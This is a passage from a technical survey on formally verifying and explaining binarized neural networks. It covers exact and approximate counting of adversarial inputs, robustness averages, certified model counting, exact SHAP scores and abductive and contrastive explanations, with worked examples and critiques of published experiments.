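Counts can also distinguish between kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues remark that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable where mistaking a tree for a car is not, so BDD4BNN counts the failures for each wrong label separately. They used it to test a 784-pixel digit network on the images within two pixel flips of each of ten test digits. On average, the network mislabeled 9.3% of these images, but all the failures were near two of the digits. It labeled some images near the 1 as a 2, and images near the 5 as a 3. It had already misread the original 5.

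Whether the failure rate matters depends on where the altered inputs come from. An attacker who can run a solver needs only one counterexample, so a low failure rate offers little protection. Sensor noise flips pixels at random. If every pattern of flips is equally likely, the failure rate is the probability that noise changes the label.

### Counting on a decision diagram

Once a network is represented as an OBDD, a program can count its solutions in a single pass from the leaves to the root. With a small extension, the same pass can count the failures at each distance from a given input. For each node, the program records how many settings of the remaining variables lead to the wrong leaf, with a separate total for each number of flips. An edge adds one flip if it disagrees with the input and none if it agrees.

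For the input 110, the wrong leaf is 0. The previous section's diagram tests x2 at node A, x1 at node B, and x3 at nodes C and D:

| Node | Ways with 0 flips | With 1 flip | With 2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Node B gets one way to fail from D, which it reaches without a flip, and one from C, which it reaches with one. Node A leads to leaf 1 if x2 keeps its value, so both ways to fail need a second flip. The last row therefore gives the number of failures at each distance and the distance to the nearest failure, which is 2. If an edge skips variables, the program must also count the ways of flipping them. The work grows linearly with the size of the diagram and, at worst, quadratically with the number of flips considered.

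BDD4BNN uses a simpler method, since its diagrams already cover only the chosen region. It counts the inputs that keep the correct label and subtracts that number from the total in the region. It can also search for the largest distance at which the failure rate stays within a limit, reusing its diagrams as the region grows or shrinks. It completed 74 of 80 searches on four networks and ten images, with limits of 0% and 3%.

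### The average distance to a change of decision

Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bit flips that changes its label. They average this over all inputs to get one figure for the network. In the running example, 011 and 110 have robustness 2 and the other six inputs have robustness 1, so the average is (2 × 2 + 6 × 1)/8 = 1.25.

A network with 256 pixels has too many inputs to visit one by one, so their algorithm works on whole sets. Let h1 be the set of inputs on which the function f is true. The algorithm then shrinks this set repeatedly:

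1. For each variable, it keeps only the inputs that stay in the set whichever value the variable takes.
2. The inputs that pass this test for every variable form the next set, h2. None of them can leave h1 with a single flip, so their robustness is at least 2.
3. Repeating the procedure on h2 gives h3, the inputs with robustness at least 3, and so on until the set is empty.
4. The inputs in one set but not the next have exactly that robustness. The algorithm counts them, multiplies by the robustness, and adds up the results.

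For y = x2 OR (x1 XOR x3), h1 has six members. The tests for x1 and x3 each leave only inputs with x2 = 1, and the test for x2 leaves those where x1 and x3 differ. So h2 contains 110 and 011, and h3 is empty. Four inputs have robustness 1 and two have robustness 2, for a sum of 8. Running the algorithm on the negation of f adds 1 each for 000 and 101, bringing the total to 10. Averaged over all 8 inputs, this again gives 1.25.

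On an SDD, each count takes linear time, but computing the sets is harder. Every step combines many diagrams with "and", and a long series of such steps can still produce a diagram of exponential size. In practice, it worked on the networks that Shi and colleagues compiled. They trained two convolutional networks to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2 in 16 × 16 images, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. (As in their other networks, the weights are real numbers.)

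| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, while their average robustness over all images differs by a factor of more than three. Shi and colleagues conclude that Network 1 is preferable because it should withstand noise and attacks better.

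The figures 11.77 and 3.62 can mislead because almost all of the 2^256 images look like static, and a network also scores well if it gives nearly all static the same label. A network that always outputs "1" would have infinite robustness. Harper's theorem, a result in combinatorics about neighbourhoods of sets of bit strings, implies that a function of 256 bits that gives each label to half of the inputs has an average robustness of at most about 7, which is roughly what a majority vote over the pixels achieves. Network 1 can reach 11.77 only if it gives one label to at least nine-tenths of all possible images. Much of its lead may therefore come from how it labels static, which has little to do with telling a 1 from a 2.

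On test images, Network 1 is still ahead, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. These figures seem more useful, and they are easier to compute. Computing them requires only the distance from each test image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, which a SAT solver can find without compiling the network.

### Estimating a count with random constraints

When a network is too large to compile into a decision diagram, an approximate counter can use its Boolean formula to estimate how often a property fails. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* proves that exact counting for BNNs is #P-hard by turning any CNF formula into a BNN query with the same number of solutions. Estimating the count within a guaranteed margin of error is easier because it takes only a modest number of calls to a SAT solver.

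The counter ApproxMC estimates the number of solutions by repeatedly cutting the set of solutions roughly in half. It picks a random subset of the input variables and randomly requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. This is an XOR constraint, and on average half of the solutions satisfy it. The counter adds such constraints until the solver can list all the remaining solutions. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2^m.

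The running example has six inputs with y = 1. The constraint "x2 XOR x3" leaves three of them, 001, 010 and 110, which gives an estimate of 3 × 2 = 6. The constraint "x1 XOR x3" leaves four, which gives an estimate of 4 × 2 = 8. An estimate from a single randomly drawn constraint can be wrong, so the counter repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. Most experiments on BNNs use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 1,000, at least 80% of runs should return an estimate between 556 and 1,800.

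A simpler method is to run the network on random inputs from the region and record how often it fails. If a tenth of the inputs fail, a hundred samples are enough to meet the same guarantee. Sampling is unreliable when failures are rare. With one failure per billion inputs, a million samples would almost certainly include none, and proving that there are no failures would require testing every input in the region. The XOR method gives the same relative guarantee however rare the failures are.

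### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues built this method into a tool called NPAQ and applied it to 1,056 formulas from 84 networks. It solved 97.1% of them, each within 24 hours. Their robustness tests used four networks and 30 MNIST images, each shrunk to 100 black-and-white pixels. The table shows the average share of altered images that the network misclassified, with the number of unfinished counts in brackets. The last three columns cover images with exactly the number of flipped pixels given in the heading.

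| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (4) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% (1) | 21.2% (4) | 38.7% (17) |

Baluta and colleagues observe that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial inputs, but this holds only at five flips, where the average leaves out 17 of the 30 images. At every smaller distance, the network with 50 and 20 hidden neurons has more adversarial inputs than the most accurate one.

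They also tested whether training on adversarial examples helps. For 11 of 16 retrained networks, the average count within two flips was higher than for the original network, and they take this to confirm an earlier claim that plain BNNs are more robust. The guarantee alone doesn't support this conclusion, because two estimates that are each off by a factor of up to 1.8 can differ by a factor of 3.24 when the true counts are equal, and the largest gap between a retrained network and its original was a factor of 1.86. Each of these regions has only 5,051 images, so running the networks on all of them would have given exact counts in a few seconds.

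Brute force could check even the largest regions in these tests. There are 75 million ways to flip five of 100 pixels, and a program that packs 64 bits into each machine word could check them all on one processor core in a few minutes, even for the network with 400 hidden neurons. NPAQ failed on 17 counts, with a time limit of one day for each.

Approximate counting is more useful for the other two applications, whose input spaces are far too large to enumerate. One concerns trojan attacks, which train a network to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a small trigger pattern. The trigger leaves 96 pixels free, so there are 2^96 possible images containing it. NPAQ's counts often disagreed with the attack's success on test images. One network gave the attacker's label to 77.7% of test images with the trigger, but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. The two measures agreed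 on the stage of training at which the attack was most effective for only 10 of 20 attacks. Here too, most possible images are static, so an attacker who expects real photographs or digits would probably still rely on the test-image results.

The other application is fairness, tested on networks that predict from 66 bits of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The query contains two copies of a network whose inputs differ only in one feature, such as gender, and NPAQ counts the inputs on which the copies disagree. Across four networks and three features (gender, race and marital status), changing the feature altered about 19% of predictions. In the network with one hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%, but in the largest network it raised the prediction for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%.

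These percentages give every combination of features the same weight, even unlikely ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. A network could therefore score badly even if it treats real applicants alike, or score well even if it doesn't. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighted counting, which gives more weight to more likely inputs, as future work.

### How accurate the estimates are

The fairness results allow a rough check on NPAQ's estimates. For each network and feature, NPAQ separately estimated the shares of inputs whose prediction stays the same, moves up or moves down. The three shares should add up to 100%, and they add up to between 98% and 103%. Tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three formulas also changed the counts by no more than about 10%, while taking 16 times as long on average. Both results suggest the typical error is much smaller than the guarantee allows.

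NPAQ did less well in a direct comparison with exact counts. Zhang and colleagues ran it and BDD4BNN, which counts exactly, on 120 robustness queries, of which NPAQ finished 115. Its estimate was within the guaranteed bounds in 89 cases (77%), too high in 19 and too low in 7. The guaranteed minimum is 80%, and a shortfall of three cases could easily be chance, but 26 misses are surprising given how accurate NPAQ seemed on the fairness formulas.

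Errors in the exact figures may explain part of the disagreement. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report average failure rates of 26% within three flips and 97% within four. But their search for safe distances found that, for four of the ten images, at most 3% of the inputs within four flips fail. The average therefore cannot be near 97%, so at least one of the two results must contain an error.

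BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ in this comparison. The speedup was greatest for small regions and narrow networks. On the network with 50 and 20 hidden neurons, BDD4BNN took 0.14 seconds for the region within two flips, and NPAQ took 188 seconds. On a network with 100 hidden neurons, BDD4BNN took 11 minutes for the region within four flips, and NPAQ took 64 minutes. BDD4BNN spends most of its time building the diagram, which grows quickly with the size of the region, whereas the size of NPAQ's formula hardly depends on the region's size.

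### Certified estimates

An approximate counter calls a SAT solver many times, and a single wrong "unsatisfiable" answer can make its estimate wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore extended their certified solver to counting. Like the solver, their counter keeps each neuron as a single constraint. It records a certificate with the number of XOR constraints it added and the solutions it then found. A separate checker checks each solution, has the solver prove that there are no others, and passes these proofs to the verified proof checker. The probability argument behind the method has a machine-checked proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.

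They tested the counter on the 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ experiments, with a limit of 5,000 seconds and the usual ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2:

| Counter | Form of the neurons | Counted | Counted and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | Clauses | 424 | – |
| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 | – |
| ApproxMC-PB | Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | 816 | – |
| ApproxMC-BNN | Built-in constraints | 868 | – |
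| ApproxMCCert | Clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| ApproxMCCert-BNN | Built-in constraints | 832 | 827 (86%) |

Built-in constraints help moderately with counting and much more with certification. A certificate has to list the value of every variable in each solution. When the constraints are encoded as clauses, this includes the auxiliary variables that encode the neurons' counts, so the files become huge and the checker runs out of time. On the queries that both pipelines certified, the one with built-in constraints was 218 times faster.

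The certificate shows that the counter followed its procedure correctly, assuming truly random constraints, but the estimate may still be off by more than a factor of 1.8 in up to a fifth of cases. The benchmark consists entirely of regions that a simple program could enumerate, so it shows that certification is practical for these formulas but not how well it works on input spaces like the 2^96 images of the trojan queries.

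### SHAP scores as weighted counts

Counting can also be used to compute SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular kind of explanation made up of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a decision. The scores are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain among players. Most software estimates them by sampling, but for a Boolean function they can be computed exactly by combining counts.

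Let V(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from the input and all others vary at random. If every setting of the other features is equally likely, V(S) is the fraction of those settings that give output 1. Fixing one more feature i changes this average by V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S). For n features, the SHAP score of i is the weighted sum of these changes over all sets S that do not contain i, where a set of size s has weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Equivalently, the score is the average change from fixing i when the features are fixed one by one, taken over every possible order.

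For the input 110 in the running example, the averages are:

| Fixed features | Settings with output 1 | V(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 of 8 | 3/4 |
| x1 = 1 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| x2 = 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| x3 = 0 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| any two or all three | all | 1 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for sets of size 0, 1 and 2. Fixing x1 raises the average only when x3 is already fixed and x2 is not, so its score is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. By symmetry, x3 also scores 1/24. Fixing x2 raises the average by 1/4 when nothing else is fixed and when only x1 or only x3 is fixed, so its score is (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) × 1/4 = 4/24. The scores add up to 6/24 = 1/4, which is the output for 110 (1) minus the overall average (3/4).

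The definition involves 2^n sets, but on a deterministic and decomposable circuit a program can handle all sets of the same size together. As in plain counting, it multiplies the values of V(S) at an "and" and adds them at an "or". One pass through the circuit gives the sum of V(S) over all sets of each size, and comparing these sums for the two values of a feature gives that feature's score. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit.

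Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this algorithm to a BNN with 13 binary inputs and 13 hidden neurons that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. They wrote the network as a CNF formula without auxiliary variables, because removing such variables later could destroy the circuit's determinism. This took 1.3 hours. Turning the formula into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Computing all the scores for 100 districts took 4.2 minutes on the circuit, compared with 7.7 hours when they applied the definition directly to the network.

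The size of that gain depends heavily on the slow baseline. Thirteen bits have only 8,192 settings, fewer than the circuit has nodes. A standard method for summing over subsets can compute every V(S) for one district from a table of the network's outputs with about 53,000 additions, so an ordinary program could score all 100 districts in well under a second. The experiment shows that converting the network to a circuit and computing exact scores from it works, but not that doing so is worthwhile at this size.

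The scores also depend on which inputs the average covers. Five of the 13 bits encode a district's location relative to the ocean, and exactly one of them should be 1. If all settings of the bits are equally likely, 27 of every 32 inputs in the average describe a district with no location or with several. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features. Their algorithm also allows each feature to have its own probability, but the features must still be independent.

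### When exact SHAP is feasible

A circuit makes SHAP easy only if the network has a small circuit. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, asked which properties of a BNN ensure this, and proved three results:

- Limiting the depth does not help. Exact SHAP is NP-hard even for BNNs with one hidden layer, since such a network can encode any CNF formula.
- Limiting the width, the number of neurons per layer, makes the time polynomial, but the exponent grows with the width.
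- Limiting both the width and the neurons' thresholds removes that growth. The exponent is then a constant, whatever the depth and the number of inputs.

The method converts the network, layer by layer, into a tensor train, the chain of small matrices described in the previous section. For width W and largest threshold R, the conversion takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. The factor R^W appears because the matrices must represent the combinations of W separate counts, each up to R. The same combinations make decision diagrams extremely large.

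Binary weights matter here, since computing SHAP is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with real weights. But the bound is useful only for narrow networks. With 5 neurons per layer and thresholds up to 10, R^W is 100,000. With 100 neurons per layer, it is about 10^70 even if no threshold exceeds 5. All four networks in the NPAQ robustness tests have a layer of at least 50 neurons, so the bound is far too large to be useful for them, although a particular network may still have a small circuit.

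Marzouk and colleagues relax the assumption that features are independent. Their algorithm accepts any input distribution that is itself a tensor train, including one that requires exactly one of the five location bits to be 1. The distribution can also be the list of observed examples, and then the average covers the districts in the data set instead of all 8,192 bit patterns. Even then, SHAP combines some feature values from the district under study with others from a different district, so impossible combinations can reappear.

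## Computing exact explanations of single decisions

A SHAP score measures a feature's average contribution, but a user cannot determine from the scores which features were enough to settle the decision. For the input 110 in the running example, x2 = 1 is enough, because the network then outputs 1 whatever x1 and x3 are. A SAT solver can find such sets of features with the same formulas it uses for robustness proofs, and a program can also read them from a decision diagram.

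### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of input values that forces the network's decision. Every input that shares these values gets the same label, and dropping any value from the set removes this guarantee. Some researchers call it a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features whose values we can change to alter the decision while keeping all the others fixed. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a loan, where an abductive explanation gives the reasons the bank granted it and a contrastive explanation shows a rejected applicant what prevented approval.

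The decision for 110 has two explanations of each kind:

| Kind | Set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | x2 = 1 | y is true whenever x2 is |
| Abductive | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | x1 XOR x3 is true |
| Contrastive | x1, x2 | flipping both gives 000, with output 0 |
| Contrastive | x2, x3 | flipping both gives 101, with output 0 |

A subset-minimal explanation need not be the smallest. We cannot shorten {x1 = 1, x3 = 0}, since x1 = 1 alone allows 101 and x3 = 0 alone allows 000, and both inputs have the other label. But {x2 = 1} is also an explanation, and it is half as long. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the input's robustness as Shi and colleagues define it, the fewest flips that change the label.

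Explanations can be long and numerous even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron with threshold k outputs true and L of its literals are true. Any k of those literals form an abductive explanation, and any L − k + 1 of them form a contrastive one. If the neuron has 784 input pixels, a threshold of 392 and all its literals true, it has about 10^234 abductive explanations, each with 392 pixels.

Contrastive explanations come with a weaker guarantee than abductive ones. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that they make a change of decision possible but do not ensure it. If a pixel has several grey levels, some new levels may change the label while others do not. A binary feature has only one other value, so flipping every feature in the explanation changes the decision, as long as all other features stay the same.

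Their paper proposes a stronger kind of explanation, which lists both the new values and the features that must stay unchanged. For the function "(x1 and x2) or x3" and the input 100, whose output is 0, setting x2 to 1 changes the output to 1 as long as x1 stays at 1, whatever x3 is. Setting x3 to 1 also changes the output to 1, whatever x1 and x2 are.

When a network has more than two labels, a user may want to know why it read a digit as a 7 and not as a 1. Darwiche handles this by merging all the labels except the desired one into a single class. In a SAT query, replacing the condition "the label is not 7" with "the label is 1" is enough.

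### One solver call per feature

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with the whole input and delete what is not needed:

1. Fix every feature to its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input that agrees with the values still fixed but gets a different label.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

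For 110, the result depends on the order in which the features take their turns:

| Order | Freed | Still fixed | Input with output 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | none | x1 stays free |
| | x2 | x3 = 0 | 000 | x2 fixed again |
| | x3 | x2 = 1 | none | x3 stays free |
| x2, x1, x3 | x2 | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | none | x2 stays free |
| | x1 | x3 = 0 | 000 | x1 fixed again |
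| | x3 | x1 = 1 | 101 | x3 fixed again |

The first order gives {x2 = 1} and the second gives {x1 = 1, x3 = 0}.

The algorithm needs to try freeing each feature only once, because freeing more features can only add counterexamples. A feature that it had to fix again is therefore still necessary at the end, when fewer of the others are fixed.

The same procedure run in reverse finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with all features free, fixes them one at a time, and frees a feature again if fixing it prevents the label from changing. With the order x1, x2, x3, it leaves {x2, x3} free.

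Explaining the decision for a 784-pixel image takes up to 784 solver calls. Each call resembles a robustness query, except that the free pixels can take any value, so the region of inputs to check grows as the algorithm frees more pixels. A solver can often save calls by returning a core, the subset of fixed values used in its proof. If the proof for the full image used only 200 pixels, the algorithm can free the other 584 at once.

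### Listing every explanation

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. If we fix some features and free the rest, the decision can change exactly when the free features include a whole contrastive explanation. The fixed features therefore force the decision exactly when they include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets. For the input 110, the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so the abductive explanations are {x2} and {x1, x3}. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

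Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality by translating both kinds of explanation into terms that SAT researchers already used. The input's values, the network's formula and the condition "a different label" cannot all hold together. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that keeps this contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. Raymond Reiter had shown in the 1980s, in work on fault diagnosis, that each set of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all the sets of the other kind. Solver developers have many algorithms for finding both kinds of set, and these need only small changes to compute explanations.

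The duality also leads to a method for listing all the explanations of a decision. In each round, the program picks a smallest set of features that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and contains no abductive explanation found so far. It fixes these features and calls the solver:

| Round | Fixed | Input with output 0 | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 000 | contrastive: x1, x2 |
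| 2 | x1 = 1 | 101 | contrastive: x2, x3 |
| 3 | x2 = 1 | none | abductive: x2 = 1 |
| 4 | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | none | abductive: x1 = 1, x3 = 0 |

After round 4, no candidates remain, so the list is complete. In a larger network, the solver's counterexample usually differs from the input in more features than necessary, so the program first uses the reverse procedure above to shrink this difference to a contrastive explanation.

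The first abductive explanation found this way is a smallest one, because every abductive explanation must share a feature with each contrastive explanation already found, and no smaller set does. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that optimization solvers can do this in practice, and that this method is often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly. Users who stop early still get valid explanations, which is useful because a decision can have exponentially many.

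### Reading explanations from a diagram

A decision diagram makes each test in the deletion algorithm fast. A program fixes some variables and checks whether the leaf for the opposite decision is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the diagram's size. The program can also collect all the explanations in one formula, the complete reason that Darwiche describes.

The program works from the leaves to the start. At each node, let l be the input's own literal for the tested variable, f the result for the edge that agrees with the input, and g the result for the other edge. The node's result is "f and (l or g)". In words, the decision must hold with the variable's actual value, and either we fix that value or the decision must also hold with the opposite one. For the diagram of the running example and the input 110, this gives:

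| Node | Tests | Agreeing edge (f) | Other edge (g) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | x3 | false | true | false |
| D | x3 | true | false | x3 = 0 |
| B | x1 | x3 = 0 | false | x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 |
| A | x2 | true | x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 | x2 = 1, or both x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 |

The result for A contains the two abductive explanations, joined by "or". Multiplying it out gives "(x1 = 1 or x2 = 1) and (x2 = 1 or x3 = 0)", whose two clauses are the contrastive explanations. Expanding the complete reason like this can take exponential time, because the list of explanations can be far longer than the complete reason.

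Zhang and colleagues derive explanations from decision diagrams that cover only a region around an image. They took a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons and an image of a 1, and let only the 28 pixels in the top row vary. They found sets of top-row values that make the network classify the image as a 2, and others that make it classify the image as a 5. Each set guarantees its classification only if the pixels outside the top row keep their original values.

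They also computed essential features, the values shared by all inputs in the region that have a given label. These values are necessary for the label, unlike an abductive explanation, which is sufficient for it. For example, the only inputs within two flips of 110 with output 0 are 000 and 101, so x2 = 0 is essential for that output.

Changing one pixel in a minimal explanation does not necessarily change the prediction, although Zhang and colleagues write that it would. The explanation {x2 = 1} for 110 is minimal, but flipping x2 gives 100, and the output is still 1. Minimality only ensures that some input with x2 = 0 gets a different label.

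### Three pixels that fix a digit

Shi and colleagues compiled a convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy, then looked for the shortest abductive explanations of two correct decisions. For an image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 were enough. For an image of a 1, the explanation consisted of patches of black pixels on the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

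They then kept these three white pixels and redrew the rest, turning the 0 into something that looks like a 1. The network still labelled it 0. They did the same in the other direction and report similar results for other pairs of digits. They didn't need to search for such images, because the explanation guarantees the label of every image that contains the three white pixels. There are 2^253 of these, one-eighth of all possible images.

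Shi and colleagues conclude that the network has learned which pixels best separate 0s from 1s in the training images, but not the conceptual difference between the two digits. The fooling images support this conclusion, which could not be inferred from the network's test accuracy of 98.74%. But if one of those three pixels is black, other pixels can determine the label. A longer explanation of the same 0 might also look more like a digit.

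The compiled network also revealed pixels that never affect any decision. Some lie along the right and bottom borders, which no filter covers. Others lie near the middle, where only one second-layer filter uses them, and the output neuron does not depend on that filter. Although these middle pixels are connected to the next layer, they cannot appear in an abductive explanation.

### How long the search takes

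Most networks are too large to compile, so their explanations must come from solver calls. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) timed the deletion algorithm on binary spiking networks, which are related to BNNs and receive their input over several time steps. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs from step to step, fires when the total reaches its threshold, and then resets the total to zero.

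In the experiments, each network was translated into a causal model made of Boolean equations. The algorithm was then run with the solver Z3 on two encodings, one that used only Boolean formulas (SAT) and one that also allowed sums of integers (SMT). All the networks had 784 inputs and one hidden layer. Those with weights of 0 and 1 distinguished three digits with roughly 92 to 95% accuracy, and those with weights of −1, 0 and 1 distinguished all ten.

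| Weights | Hidden neurons | SAT time | SMT time | Mean explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 seconds | 98 pixels |
| 0, 1 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 seconds | 214 pixels |
| 0, 1 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 seconds | 164 pixels |
| −1, 0, 1 | 32 | – | 1 hour | 280 pixels |
| −1, 0, 1 | 64 | – | 47 minutes | 432 pixels |
| −1, 0, 1 | 128 | – | 16 minutes | 437 pixels |

The SAT times of 6 to 11 hours should not count against SAT solvers in general, because the Boolean formula that Kar and colleagues use for a neuron lists every set of inputs large enough to make it fire. For a neuron with 100 connected inputs and a threshold of 50, there are about 7 × 10^29 such sets. A sequential counter expresses the same condition with 5,000 auxiliary variables. The SMT encoding writes the condition as a sum instead, and was 44 to 209 times faster.

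Explaining the larger networks with three-valued weights took less time, possibly because their explanations keep more pixels. A pixel is kept when a solver call finds a counterexample, and the solver can stop at the first one, whereas freeing a pixel requires proving that none exists.

The number of solver calls the algorithm makes grows linearly with the number of inputs, but the time each call takes does not. Kar and colleagues mistakenly describe the total running time as linear and take this as a guarantee that the algorithm scales.

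Exact explanations of BNNs can also be much faster to compute. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) took about half a second per image to explain the decisions of BNNs that distinguish two MNIST digits. They reused Jia and Rinard's encoder and kept each neuron as pseudo-Boolean inequalities. Their explanations averaged 19 to 30 pixels.

The tasks differ in difficulty, since distinguishing two digits is easier than distinguishing three. Kar and colleagues also require an explanation to force the state of every output neuron at a given time step, while Izza and colleagues require it to force only the winning label. This stricter requirement alone would make Kar and colleagues' explanations longer.

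### Shorter explanations with exceptions

Few people could make sense of an explanation with 214 pixels, let alone 437. Searching for a smallest explanation helps only if a short one exists, and for a single neuron all minimal explanations have the same length. Izza and colleagues shorten explanations by allowing exceptions. The fixed values in a probabilistic explanation must preserve the label for at least a given share, such as 99%, of the inputs that contain them.

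Under this relaxation, trying to remove each feature once may no longer be enough, because fixing more features can lower the share of inputs with the same output. In the running example, the input 111 has output 1, as do 75% of all inputs. Among inputs with x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, only 50% have that output. A set can therefore fail the test after we remove any single feature, yet pass it after we remove several.

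To be certain that an explanation is subset-minimal, a program would have to check every subset of it. Izza and colleagues settle for local minimality, which means that no single feature can be removed. They cite an experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal.

Their algorithm starts from an exact explanation and tries to remove further features. At each step, an approximate model counter estimates how many inputs keep the label. They tested it on seven BNNs, with 100 images each and a required share of 99%:

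| Digits | Exact: pixels | Exact: seconds | 99%: pixels | 99%: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345 |
| 1 or 6 | 25.6 | 0.52 | 9.0 | 126 |
| 1 or 8 | 29.3 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 150 |
| 2 or 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 28 |
| 2 or 8 | 29.6 | 0.48 | 12.6 | 169 |
| 3 or 8 | 29.7 | 0.48 | 11.8 | 118 |
| 4 or 9 | 26.1 | 0.47 | 9.8 | 88 |

For six of the seven networks, allowing explanations to have 1% exceptions removed more than half of their pixels. It also made the search about 60 to 680 times slower, because finding a probabilistic explanation requires counting inputs, while finding an exact one requires only yes-or-no answers from a solver. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of the 100 searches ran out of time.

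With the usual tolerance, the counter's estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8, so a set that seems to preserve the label for 99% of inputs might do so for only 55%. Counting the exceptions would be safer, because an estimate of 1% would then mean a true share of exceptions between about 0.6% and 1.8%.

Sampling is a simpler alternative. Izza and colleagues give a bound by which about 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. In their preliminary tests, sampling and counting gave similar results for required shares of up to 97%. They chose the counter for BNNs because its guarantee is stronger at 99%.

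### Many valid explanations

For the input 110, a user who receives {x2 = 1} learns nothing about x1, although x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 together would also have settled the decision. Both explanations are correct, and which one the algorithm returns depends only on the order in which it frees the features. If x1 stood for an applicant's gender, a lender could abuse this by freeing x1 first and presenting an explanation that does not mention gender.

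Listing all the explanations removes this freedom when the list is short enough, and a summary may do when it is too long. Izza and colleagues describe formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. For 110, all three features score 1/2. On their seven BNNs, 28 to 48 features on average scored above zero, roughly one and a half times as many as in a single explanation. They computed these sets in under two seconds. The method also accepts a partial list of explanations, so some relevant pixels may be missing.

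Whether a feature matters does not depend on the order. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An auditor can therefore look for a contrastive explanation that includes gender, without listing the abductive ones. For 110, the contrastive explanation {x1, x2} would show that x1 matters.

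### Inputs that never occur

An abductive explanation holds for every setting of the free pixels, and nearly all of these settings look like static. The algorithm may have to keep a pixel only because some meaningless image would otherwise get a different label, which makes the explanation longer than a user who sees only real digits needs. Probabilistic explanations can instead be too short, because real digits make up such a tiny fraction of all images that every one of them could fall within the permitted 1% of exceptions.

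Adding a constraint on the inputs solves the problem if someone can write the constraint down. Suppose x1 and x3 are never both 1 in the running example. This rules out 101, the only input with x1 = 1 and output 0, so x1 = 1 alone is now enough to explain the decision on 110. Adding a constraint never invalidates a set that already forces the decision, so explanations can only get shorter or stay the same.

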